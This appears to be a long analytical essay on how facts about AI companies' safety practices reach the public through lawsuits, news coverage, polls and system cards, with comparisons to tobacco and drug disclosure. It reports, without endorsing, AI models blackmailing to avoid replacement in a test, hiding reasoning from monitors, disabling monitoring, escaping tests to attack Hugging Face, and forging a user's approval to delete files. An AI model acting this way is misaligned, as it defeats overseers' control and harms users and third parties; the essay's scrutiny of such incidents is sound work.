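Lawsuits are slow. The public learned about Anthropic's first pirated books roughly four years after the company downloaded them, and about Sutskever's memo after two years. That is soon enough to compensate authors or judge a company's leaders, but too late to influence the release of the model in question. But some of the conduct described in California's complaint was less than two months old. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, though Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

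Somebody also needs legal grounds to sue, so court records contain the most information about subjects on which a particular person or company has lost something. Authors own copyrights, so there is a lot of evidence about books. But if a company's monitor misses nine of 50 staged escape attempts and nobody is harmed, probably no one can sue the company. California's law on frontier AI did not require a report of the July breach, so the state is relying on older and much broader laws.

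Legal action could make companies more or less candid. Bonta supports the case against OpenAI partly with the company's own disclosures, including its admission in October that agents used inside the company could disable its monitoring. Other developers' lawyers may therefore advise them to publish less. But California also objects to what OpenAI did not publish, and a company that had disclosed all 80 cases would be harder to accuse of hiding them. The investigation evidently did not silence OpenAI, which made the October admission after receiving the subpoena and published research on the difficulty of supervising more capable models a month later. It is too early to know whether the lawsuit will make the company disclose less.

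In September, Bonta and attorneys general from across the country asked Congress to give government investigators access to AI companies' records after an incident and have them publish what they find. These investigations would not need an injured plaintiff, and a settlement could not end them before the public saw the results.

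## What does press attention add, and what does it distort?

Newsrooms usually work faster than courts and reach far more people. Reporters and editors also change an internal fact as they choose it over other stories, check it against documents or other sources, and put it into ordinary words. They ask the company about it, which often produces the first official answer. Other outlets then repeat the story, usually in a shorter form. How accurately the fact reaches the public depends a good deal on whether it came from a leaked document, a company's own report or anonymous sources.

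### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters obtained an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should accept when training Meta's models. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", to give false medical information, and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. One sample answer that Meta rated acceptable praised an eight-year-old's looks.

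In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, Hendrix (2025) asked the Reuters reporter behind the story about the document. Horwitz replied that Meta was using it to train its models. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist. An "acceptable" answer was one that staff would not adjust the model to prevent, not necessarily a good one. The document therefore showed what Meta permitted, but not how often its chatbots talked to children in this way.

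Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent" with company policy, according to Particle.news' *Meta Revises AI Chatbot Guidelines Following Fatal Lure of Elderly User*. Horwitz thought the text was too clear to be a mistake. Senior staff may have approved the 200 pages without reading them all. If so, the approval process failed even if nobody meant to allow the answers.

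Meta's lawyers had approved the passage about romantic talk with children, but a question from Reuters was enough to make the company remove it. Meta was still revising the rest when the story came out.

The day after publication, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the rules. In a statement from his office (2025), he complained that Meta had retracted them only after it "got CAUGHT". Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, made a similar complaint in a letter published by his office. He had already written to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023, but this time he could cite Meta's own rules.

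Some outlets made Meta's chatbot rules sound worse than they were. Salon (2025) told readers that the rules permitted "sexual conversations with minors", and Computing's headline was *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*. *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025) kept the document's wording. Reuters had reported that the rules forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The original wording was already bad, and overstating it gave Meta a claim it could deny.

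Reuters published a second story that day, about Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef from New Jersey whose mind had been failing since a stroke. A Meta chatbot told Wongbandue that it was a real woman and gave an address in New York where they could meet. Wongbandue fell on the way there and died of the injuries. The story showed readers a person who had been harmed, but the passage about children did not apply because Wongbandue was an adult. The relevant rule was the one that let chatbots present themselves as real people. The Particle.news headline combined the two stories and implied that Meta had changed its rules because of the death.

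Specialists also learned something. Willison understood why Meta had kept the rules confidential but found it frustrating, because such documents are among the best descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave.

### A blackmail test that Anthropic published itself

In May 2025, Anthropic described a test of its new model, Claude Opus 4, in a 120-page system card. According to the passage, which Willison quotes, testers told the model that it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that another AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

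In the test, Claude threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair in 84% of runs, according to Notebookcheck, which called the set-up narrow. Anthropic said this happened when the model could only choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement, and that it strongly preferred ethical methods when it had more options. The test was informative, because the model could have accepted its replacement and usually didn't. But the 84% figure is not an estimate of how often Claude blackmails people in ordinary use.

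The headlines left out most of this. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* sounds like a general rule about the system, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* sounds like a real incident at work. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* also misidentified the victim, since the engineer worked for the fictional company and not for Anthropic.

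All three articles explained further down that this was a test, and the BBC's also said that the model had only two choices. The reporters had understood the system card, and anyone who finished the article would have too. Adding "in a test" to the headlines would have fixed most of the problem.

The same system card contained two findings that arguably mattered more but did not make the headline. Fortune (2025) reported that early versions of the model had complied with dangerous requests when given harmful instructions, a problem Anthropic later reduced. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that Anthropic had, for the first time, placed a model at the third of its four risk levels, largely because it might help people make weapons.

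The headlines also made Claude look like an exception. Willison reported that Anthropic later ran similar tests on 16 models, including its competitors', and emphasised that the problem was not unique to its own. By then the story was associated with one company. In November 2026, Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, still used the 84% figure to argue that Anthropic had no business lecturing anyone about responsible AI, though Wilcox did mention that the test was an extreme simulation. Using the figure against the company that published it does little to encourage that company to publish similar results.

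### What unnamed employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. The article cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. It mixed claims about the models with claims about what people thought of them:

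| What the sources reported | Kind of claim | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones | Fact | That they exist, and some of what they can do |
| Some models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests | Fact, but loosely defined | Only the incidents that companies or victims have made public |
| The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for monitors | Fact | Very little without the model's name, the test or how often it happened |
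| Staff are debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training them | Fact about a debate | Partly, since some staff also argue about this in public |
| Many employees think the strongest models can't be released safely | Fact about opinions | Not how many employees think so |
| Executives are out of touch and may put profit before safety | Opinion | Only by comparing it with what the executives do |

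The strongest support for the first claim came from the companies. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) had covered a report in which Anthropic described a stronger model that it used heavily for coding and generating data but did not plan to release.

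Two dozen sources can establish that a debate is going on, but they are weak evidence of how widespread the worry is among staff. The companies employ thousands, some of the sources may have been outsiders, and worried staff are more likely to talk to a reporter than staff who aren't.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. In the replies that Mills quoted, neither company denied that the models were hard to control. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the article included no response from executives to the charge that they would choose profit over safety.

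Lawmakers responded within about a day. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected the reactions of three Democratic senators and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year, Chris Van Hollen said Congress had to step up, and Sanders demanded an immediate pause in advanced AI development. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, which would have addressed the report's main weakness.

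TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) also brought the story to readers of celebrity news who don't normally read about AI companies. It explained both technical problems in a sentence or two each and credited Axios throughout. Axios' sources had seen patterns of hidden reasoning in the most advanced models, but TMZ told its readers it was now "impossible to know what the A.I. is thinking".

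Other versions made the story more alarming without adding evidence. Raw Story's headline, *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026), described worry as terror. Under the headline *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, Tom's Hardware asked whether this was the beginning of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. These articles all relied on Axios for the situation inside the companies. Someone who saw the story on four sites might reasonably have thought it was well confirmed, even though it came from a single report.

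### A second story, and a denial

The next day, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, citing unnamed sources, that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. An alternative headline for the article called this "surrendering human free will", which is a much bigger claim.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to attribute that view to him. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The first article had quoted him as saying there were many cases where people would want to stay in charge.

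The news agency AFP then pointed out, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks, including one from February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Alongside his statement that Claude could not yet safely build new frontier models by itself, AFP reported a figure from the company's share prospectus showing that Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. The dispute began with an overblown phrase, but it led Amodei to state his position more exactly and informed newspaper readers in Singapore of a fact about Anthropic's internal practice.

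### Which facts travel

Research on agenda-setting, the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important, began with Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most. They also measured how much attention each issue received from nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes serving the town. The voters' and the media's rankings of the issues were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.967 for the most prominent news items.

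That result came from one town and a handful of issues, and it could not show whether the press was shaping voters' concerns or responding to them. Later researchers tested this with experiments. In 1982, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder had people watch edited television news for a week. Viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defence began to rate defence as more important. In 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White reported that they had persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects at randomly chosen times. Over the following week, the articles generated extra Twitter posts on those subjects equal to about 63% of a normal day's total.

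Coverage can therefore make people care and talk about a subject, but these experiments did not test whether people remember a particular fact. In AI, companies have often chosen the subject. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, found that nearly 60% of 760 articles about AI in six British news outlets were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A year earlier, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz found that 30 years of *New York Times* coverage of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though fear of losing control of AI was growing. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and the break-ins of 2026 have probably made coverage more critical. But companies still announce their products and rarely announce that their engineers have started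 checking less of a model's work.

Facts seem to spread most widely when they involve a victim, a document, a vivid act or a company that readers have heard of. The story about Meta's rules involved a document, a famous company and, through the second Reuters story, a victim. The blackmail test involved a vivid act but no real victim. These stories all spread, so they can't prove what makes a story spread. The Opus 4 system card allows a fairer comparison because its findings came from the same company on the same day. The headline was about a threat to expose an affair rather than a change of risk level.

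Unlike the others, the Axios report offered no document, victim or particular new incident. It did have two famous companies and employees speaking against their employers' interests, and it came after months of news about escaped agents. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) had reported similar warnings and observed that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress". By November, the subject registered within a day. Repeated coverage and the events themselves probably both helped, but this sequence alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

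Slow changes in routine practice are less likely to become news. In 1965, the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued that events become news more easily if they fit between two editions of a newspaper. A murder does, but the building of a dam goes unnoticed until it opens. Much of what matters inside an AI company happens gradually, like the building of the dam. Models take over a little more of the research each month, people review a little less of it, and a test that once took weeks now takes days. These changes may never be news on any particular day. Reporters can still cover them by tying them to a number or a conflict, as AFP did with Claude's share of the code.

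### What journalists say in their defence

Reporters often point out that editors write the headlines. That explains why headlines about the blackmail test left out its conditions, but someone who reads only the headline still doesn't learn them. Exaggeration also often starts with the source. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases about health research from British universities with the news stories that followed. When a release exaggerated what a study of animals meant for humans, 86% of the stories did too, compared with 10% when the release did not. Anthropic's system card stated the test's conditions clearly, so newsrooms have less of an excuse for omitting them.

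Their defence of unnamed sources is stronger. Employees who leak have almost no legal protection, so a rule against anonymity would keep most of them out of the news. The Associated Press lets its reporters use an unnamed source only for information, not opinion or speculation, and only if the information is vital to the story, unavailable on the record and known to the source directly. By that standard, a story can include what insiders saw a model do in a test, but their view that executives are out of touch is harder to justify. Axios doesn't have to follow the AP's rules, and widespread distrust of management may be news. But readers could have judged it better if they had known how many of the sources were current employees and how many had worked with the models.

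An AI company can answer a general claim about its culture with a general assurance, but documents make a report harder to deflect. For its report on the warnings that OpenAI ignored, The New York Times relied on messages its reporters had seen, and Meta had to admit that its rules were real.

Critics also accuse AI companies of using alarm as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very powerful. The timing can look bad. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reported that within two weeks OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic is accused of hype because of its warnings. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) said the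 insiders could be badly wrong, exaggerating to get attention or money, or right.

The theory that these warnings are publicity fits a chief executive's essay better than it fits unnamed employees who accuse their chief executives of greed. Anthropic's share price doesn't settle the matter. IBTimes UK noted that the shares fell below their offer price on the day of the Axios report. They rose by about 7% six days later, when Amodei announced a delay in training the next model, but index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

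That delay shows what reporters can and can't do about the problem. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already mentioned it in October, as a warning to investors in the risk section of its prospectus. The essay later presented it as evidence of caution, and it made headlines. The blogger believed that Anthropic had really moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But nobody outside the company had seen the original date or will see the day training starts. A reporter can tell readers that the announcement is old, that the company benefits from it and that only the company can confirm it, but needs records from somebody inside to find out whether the delay happened.

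## How much does the public know, and why not more?

Nearly all American adults have heard of AI and most are worried about it, but there is little evidence that they know how companies build and test it. The evidence is limited partly because pollsters often ask people whether they are worried about AI but seldom ask factual questions about it. Almost all the available surveys are American.

### Having heard of AI

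The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96% said they knew at least a little about AI. About half had heard a lot about it, up from 26% in 2022. When asked which technology they thought of first, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, so they did not all have the same thing in mind.

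How much people say they know about AI depends on the answers a pollster offers. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults conducted from 19 to 23 March, only 45% said they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount", while 34% said "just some" and 19% "hardly anything". Many people could truthfully tell Gallup they were somewhat knowledgeable and tell Quinnipiac they knew just some, and neither poll tested what they knew.

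### Knowing particular facts

YouGov (2026) asked one of the few questions with a correct answer. In an online survey on 7 April, it told 1,000 Americans that tools like ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs, and asked them what the letters stand for, without looking it up. Only 34% correctly chose "large language model", and 48% were not sure. Even among people who used AI every day, only 41% were right. But this question tests vocabulary, and someone can know what the letters mean and nothing about safety testing, or the reverse.

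More people have seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real than have heard that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up, according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53.3% agreed they had been given such an answer, and 65.6% agreed that AI may answer a factual question wrongly. Only 46.6% agreed that they had heard people say AI can "hallucinate", and 39.7% that they knew what the word meant.

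People can learn about false answers by using a chatbot, but not about developers' internal practices, and none of these questions covered such a practice. The closest was a statement that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% agreed and 33% disagreed. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. But the statement is ambiguous, and some people may have agreed because a chatbot normally waits for a request.

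Anthropic compared the views of 10,980 US adults with those of 1,334 of its own employees, all surveyed in August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about what it would be able to do in the future. About a quarter of each thought a current system could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues report in *The AI expectations gap* (2026).

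The survey measures what people expect, so it can't show how much of the gap between staff and the public comes from inside knowledge. TecnoAndroid objects that inside knowledge should have made staff disagree with the public about the present too. This is a reasonable objection, but staff could have seen how fast unreleased models were improving, which would mainly affect their forecasts. Their forecasts may also differ because they chose to work at an AI company and many will gain financially if it succeeds.

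### Being worried

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, as were 70% of those who said they knew hardly anything about it. Worry is therefore far more common than specific knowledge, and people can worry without knowing much. But knowledge does not seem to reassure them. Half of those who claimed to know a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything.

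A truck driver can reasonably fear losing work to AI without knowing what is in a system card. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov ran for Anthropic in late 2025, job loss was the most common fear, at 64%. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that fear of a rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%.

Fear of extinction looks much more common when pollsters ask about it directly. In late September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the second release with that title). In October, 33% told ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos that there was a high risk of human extinction from AI's growth, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.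 These results are compatible, because someone can be somewhat concerned about a danger without considering it a high risk, or without thinking of it when other fears are on the same list.

The concern is also older than most of the evidence about what happens inside AI companies. In July 2023, three in four Democrats and Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The group that commissioned the poll favours a cautious approach to AI.

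### Before and after the Hugging Face breach

No published poll appears to have asked people whether they had heard of the July 2026 breach. In the closest, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, about 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The true share may be lower, because people exaggerate how much news they follow. In 2009 the political scientist Markus Prior compared surveys with audience measurements and found that Americans overstated how much network television news they watched by a factor of about three.

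Without a question about awareness, outsiders can only compare opinions before and after that summer. They changed surprisingly little. The best comparison is Quinnipiac's, because it asked the same question twice. In March, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the second sample as 1,202 adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The margin in March was 3.3. The margin for a difference between two polls combines both:

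√(3.3² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.8 points

A fall of two points is well within this, so there may have been no change at all.

Polls on the pace of AI development are hard to compare, because differences in wording between pollsters can easily be larger than any effect of the breach. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% that the pace was about right and 2% that it was too slow, while 16% were not sure (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)). In October, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Opinion looks stable on these figures, but excluding Pew's unsure respondents raises its "too quickly" share to 75%, which would suggest a fall of about ten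 points by October. YouGov (2026) had found 71% in May.

People did give more worried answers to some questions as the summer went on. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, although a rise that small could be chance. Morning Consult polled the public for Anthropic in August and surveyed another 7,613 adults in September. Between the two polls, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, a change that is unlikely to be chance with samples this large. Both August polls came after the breach, so neither can serve as a baseline for measuring its effect.

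Concern had also been growing for years. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, shortly before the breach, and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Among adults under 30, that share had risen from 31% in 2021 to 55%, according to *Больше половины молодых американцев теперь боятся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

Even a sharp rise after July would not have proved that news of the breach caused it. In the same months, AI companies called for a slowdown, a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, and candidates argued about data centres before the midterm elections. Direct experience is a less likely cause. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, published by the research group Epoch AI, reports no detectable increase between June and September polls in the share of adults who had experienced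 a cyber incident. In October, 73% of Americans said there was a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, and most were probably relying on what they had heard or read. But nobody had asked the same question before the breach, so the figure may have been nearly as high in June.

The coverage may have had an effect even without a clear change in the poll results. People who already thought AI was moving too fast could have learned about the breach and given the same answer as before. To measure what people learned, a pollster would need to question the same people before and after an event, ask what they had heard about it, and ask about a detail that only those who had followed the story would know.

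### Why published facts stay with specialists

A system card is hard to read. Anthropic's 200-page card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would take an ordinary reader five to six hours, assuming about 400 words a page. Two-thirds of Americans can't say what "LLM" stands for, yet readers need to know about sandboxes, reinforcement learning and misalignment to follow a card. A card has to use some of these terms because an expert who wants to check a test needs to know exactly what the company did.

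Different companies' system cards are hard to compare. Anthropic has reported the share of outputs in which its model broke a restriction, while OpenAI has published individual cases. Each company also decides for itself what counts as dangerous, and their rating systems differ, so two models in similar-sounding categories may not be equally risky.

Most people therefore depend on the few specialists, such as Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the cards and explain them. If these specialists miss or misunderstand a passage, reporters may never hear about it or may repeat the mistake. The people best able to explain a card are often those who produced it, such as David Robinson at OpenAI, but they aren't independent while they work for the company.

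Anyone can now ask a chatbot to summarise a card in plain words. This makes the card's length and vocabulary much less of an obstacle, but it can introduce errors, as METR's investigators found when they had a model read the records of the Hugging Face breach. It also doesn't help people who have no reason to ask about the card.

### Translating one finding

Take the finding in that card that Fable 5.1, in Anthropic's own use, got around a restriction to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. For a general reader, this could become:

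> When people at Anthropic used this model, it sometimes broke a rule to finish a job. In one case, it needed the user's permission to delete something, so it made up a quotation in which the user agreed. Automatic checks caught the model breaking rules this way in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs, though they may have missed other cases.

The translation replaces a percentage with a frequency and "restriction" with an ordinary word. It also puts the example next to the number, because "got around a restriction" could describe anything from a harmless shortcut to a forged approval. Its last sentence adds a warning that an expert would supply without thinking.

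A careful translator would also ask what counts as an "output", which might be one short reply or hours of work, and how many outputs there were, since 0.01% is 100 cases out of a million but 100,000 out of a billion. Readers would want to know how much damage these cases did and whether other companies' models do the same. Good translation therefore needs someone who understands the test and can question the company, as well as someone who writes clearly.

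One practical precaution for readers is to back up any files that an AI agent can delete.

### When do people use disclosed information?

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil explain why some disclosure laws change behaviour and others don't. They describe a cycle in which an organisation publishes information, people notice and understand it, and some of them choose differently. The organisation then notices their choices and improves, or at least has a reason to. If any step fails, the information may have no effect.

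Fung, Graham and Weil argue that the information has to become part of a choice people already make. It must matter to something they want, be easy to understand, and reach them at the time and place of the decision. A restaurant grade in the window meets these conditions. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 failed to meet them because most people who heard that the level had risen from yellow to orange had no idea what to do differently.

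News about AI safety often resembles the terrorism alerts. People learn that the danger is growing, but not which of their own choices it should affect. The possibilities vary a lot between groups:

| Who | A choice they already make | A fact that could affect it | Why it often doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | Which chatbot to open | How often each one makes things up | Companies measure it differently, and many people use whatever comes with their phone or job |
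| People who use AI agents | What an agent may do without asking | Whether models get around approval rules | The finding is deep in a system card |
| Businesses | Which model to build on, and what access to give it | How well its safeguards work | Few companies publish comparable measurements |
| Voters | Which candidate to support | Whether companies keep their safety promises | Few people think either major party handles AI better |
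| Third parties such as Hugging Face | Often none that involves the developer | Whether agents escape from tests | They are not customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere |

YouGov asked people how much they would let an AI agent spend on shopping without their final approval. More than half (56%) would not let it shop for them at all, and another 24% would want to approve every purchase. People in the second group would surely want to know that a model once made up a user's approval. A safe shopping service should require the user to confirm the payment on a separate screen that the agent can't control, and customers can look for this.

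Most findings are harder to connect with a choice people can make. About half of US adults never use chatbots, and Gottfried and colleagues found that no more than about one in ten use Claude, so few people could respond to a bad result in Anthropic's card by leaving. Claude's users may also not be the people in danger. OpenAI's customers were not the main victims of the Hugging Face breach, so a customer who switched to a more careful developer would mostly have been protecting other people.

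Political choices are better suited to dangers of this kind, because a law can protect everyone. But a single vote hardly ever decides an election, and the economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that this gives voters little practical reason to study policy in detail. His argument explains fairly well why someone might be very worried about AI and still never open a system card.

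### Are informed intermediaries enough?

Perhaps the public doesn't need to know more. Few passengers read aircraft safety reports. Most rely on regulators, engineers and reporters to read them and warn of problems. On this view, AI developers should write for people who can understand and use the details, and it doesn't matter if everyone else ignores what they publish.

The political scientist Arthur Lupia found good evidence that people can manage with very little information. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated, competing proposals to reform car insurance. For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Lupia questioned voters as they left the polls in Los Angeles County. Those who knew little about the proposals but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like the well-informed.

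Intermediaries have also been useful in AI. Adevărul's *Sute de agenți AI au scăpat de sub control* says that OpenAI's own report left out how many agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the public learned the number from METR and Redwood Research. The article is a Romanian newspaper's summary of a Politico story, so a finding from three investigators reached ordinary readers on another continent without their opening a technical report. The public also seems willing to delegate scrutiny of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making these companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

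The comparison with aircraft is weaker than it looks because aviation investigators have legal powers, while METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's invitation and its approval of what they could publish. If intermediaries have no right to the facts, the public is relying on the company to choose what the intermediaries see.

Lupia's short cut may also work less well for AI. Voters in 1988 could guess what the insurance industry wanted and why. AI companies' positions are harder to interpret, because the same companies warn about the technology, race to build it, and sometimes ask for stricter laws. About three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, so many may be suspicious of a law because the companies support it. Voters would need a source they recognise and trust, and few people outside the field are likely to have heard of METR.

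Mass awareness might not solve the problem. The public was already worried in 2023 and overwhelmingly favoured independent standards by September 2026, but Congress still had not passed a law requiring them, so more worry would probably add little. Knowledge of specific problems might help, because legislators can't tell what to change from "AI is moving too fast", but they can from a demand that companies report escapes from their tests.

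For technical details, intermediaries are enough if they have guaranteed access and someone has the power to act on their findings. An engineer can fix a faulty monitor without the public knowing how it works. But experts have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept so that AI can develop faster. To have a say in that, people need to know at least that developers use powerful models before releasing them, that some models have escaped during tests, and that the companies still decide much of what outsiders learn. A three-question poll could measure how many people already know this.

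## What happened when other industries had to disclose?

Companies in six other industries have had to reveal facts they once kept private, and researchers have spent decades measuring the results. Disclosure often changed what the companies did, although regulators, lawyers and other engineers used the information more than ordinary people did. For chemicals and restaurants, later researchers found that early studies had overstated how well disclosure worked.

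### Tobacco: internal research that came out decades late

In the 1950s, independent researchers published strong evidence that smoking kills, including a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The tobacco companies had also done research that confirmed the danger, but one executive stated that "doubt is our product". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how the companies stressed uncertainty in public and supported research organisations that would call for more studies.

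The first federal rule made companies disclose hardly any of this. From 1966, each cigarette pack had to carry a one-line warning that smoking might be hazardous. The companies had lobbied for this line in place of a stronger warning, and had fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. The federal rule also stopped states from going further.

The tobacco companies' internal papers became public through a leak. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had copied them. In one document, from 1963, the company's top lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive. Weeks before the package arrived, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under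 oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

States were also starting to sue the companies for the cost of treating sick smokers, and discovery in these cases produced tens of millions of pages. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general. The companies agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years and to put their documents online.

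Lawyers, historians and regulators made the most use of the documents. In 2006 a federal judge relied on them in ruling that the companies had conspired to deceive the public. The documents' effect on smoking is harder to see. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 25% in 1997, before most of the documents were public. By 2022 about 12% did, but cigarettes had also become much more expensive, partly because of the settlement.

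*The California Report* concludes that publication is not enough and that someone independent must verify a company's claims, because a company can distort how people understand evidence that is already public. The report does not claim that AI developers share the tobacco companies' motives. AI is a harder case than tobacco in one respect, because researchers need the developer's help to study an unreleased model, whereas they could study smokers without the tobacco companies' help.

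### Drugs: failed trials that only the regulator saw

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, including the failures. For a long time, companies had no general duty to show those results to doctors. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared what the FDA saw with what journals published for 12 antidepressants. Turner's team obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, partly through freedom-of-information requests, according to NEJM Clinician, and looked for the matching journal articles.

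The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues thought made the result look positive, and only three were presented much as the FDA had judged them. To a doctor who read every article, 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, would have seemed positive, but the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the articles than in the full data. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing results or journals had rejected them.

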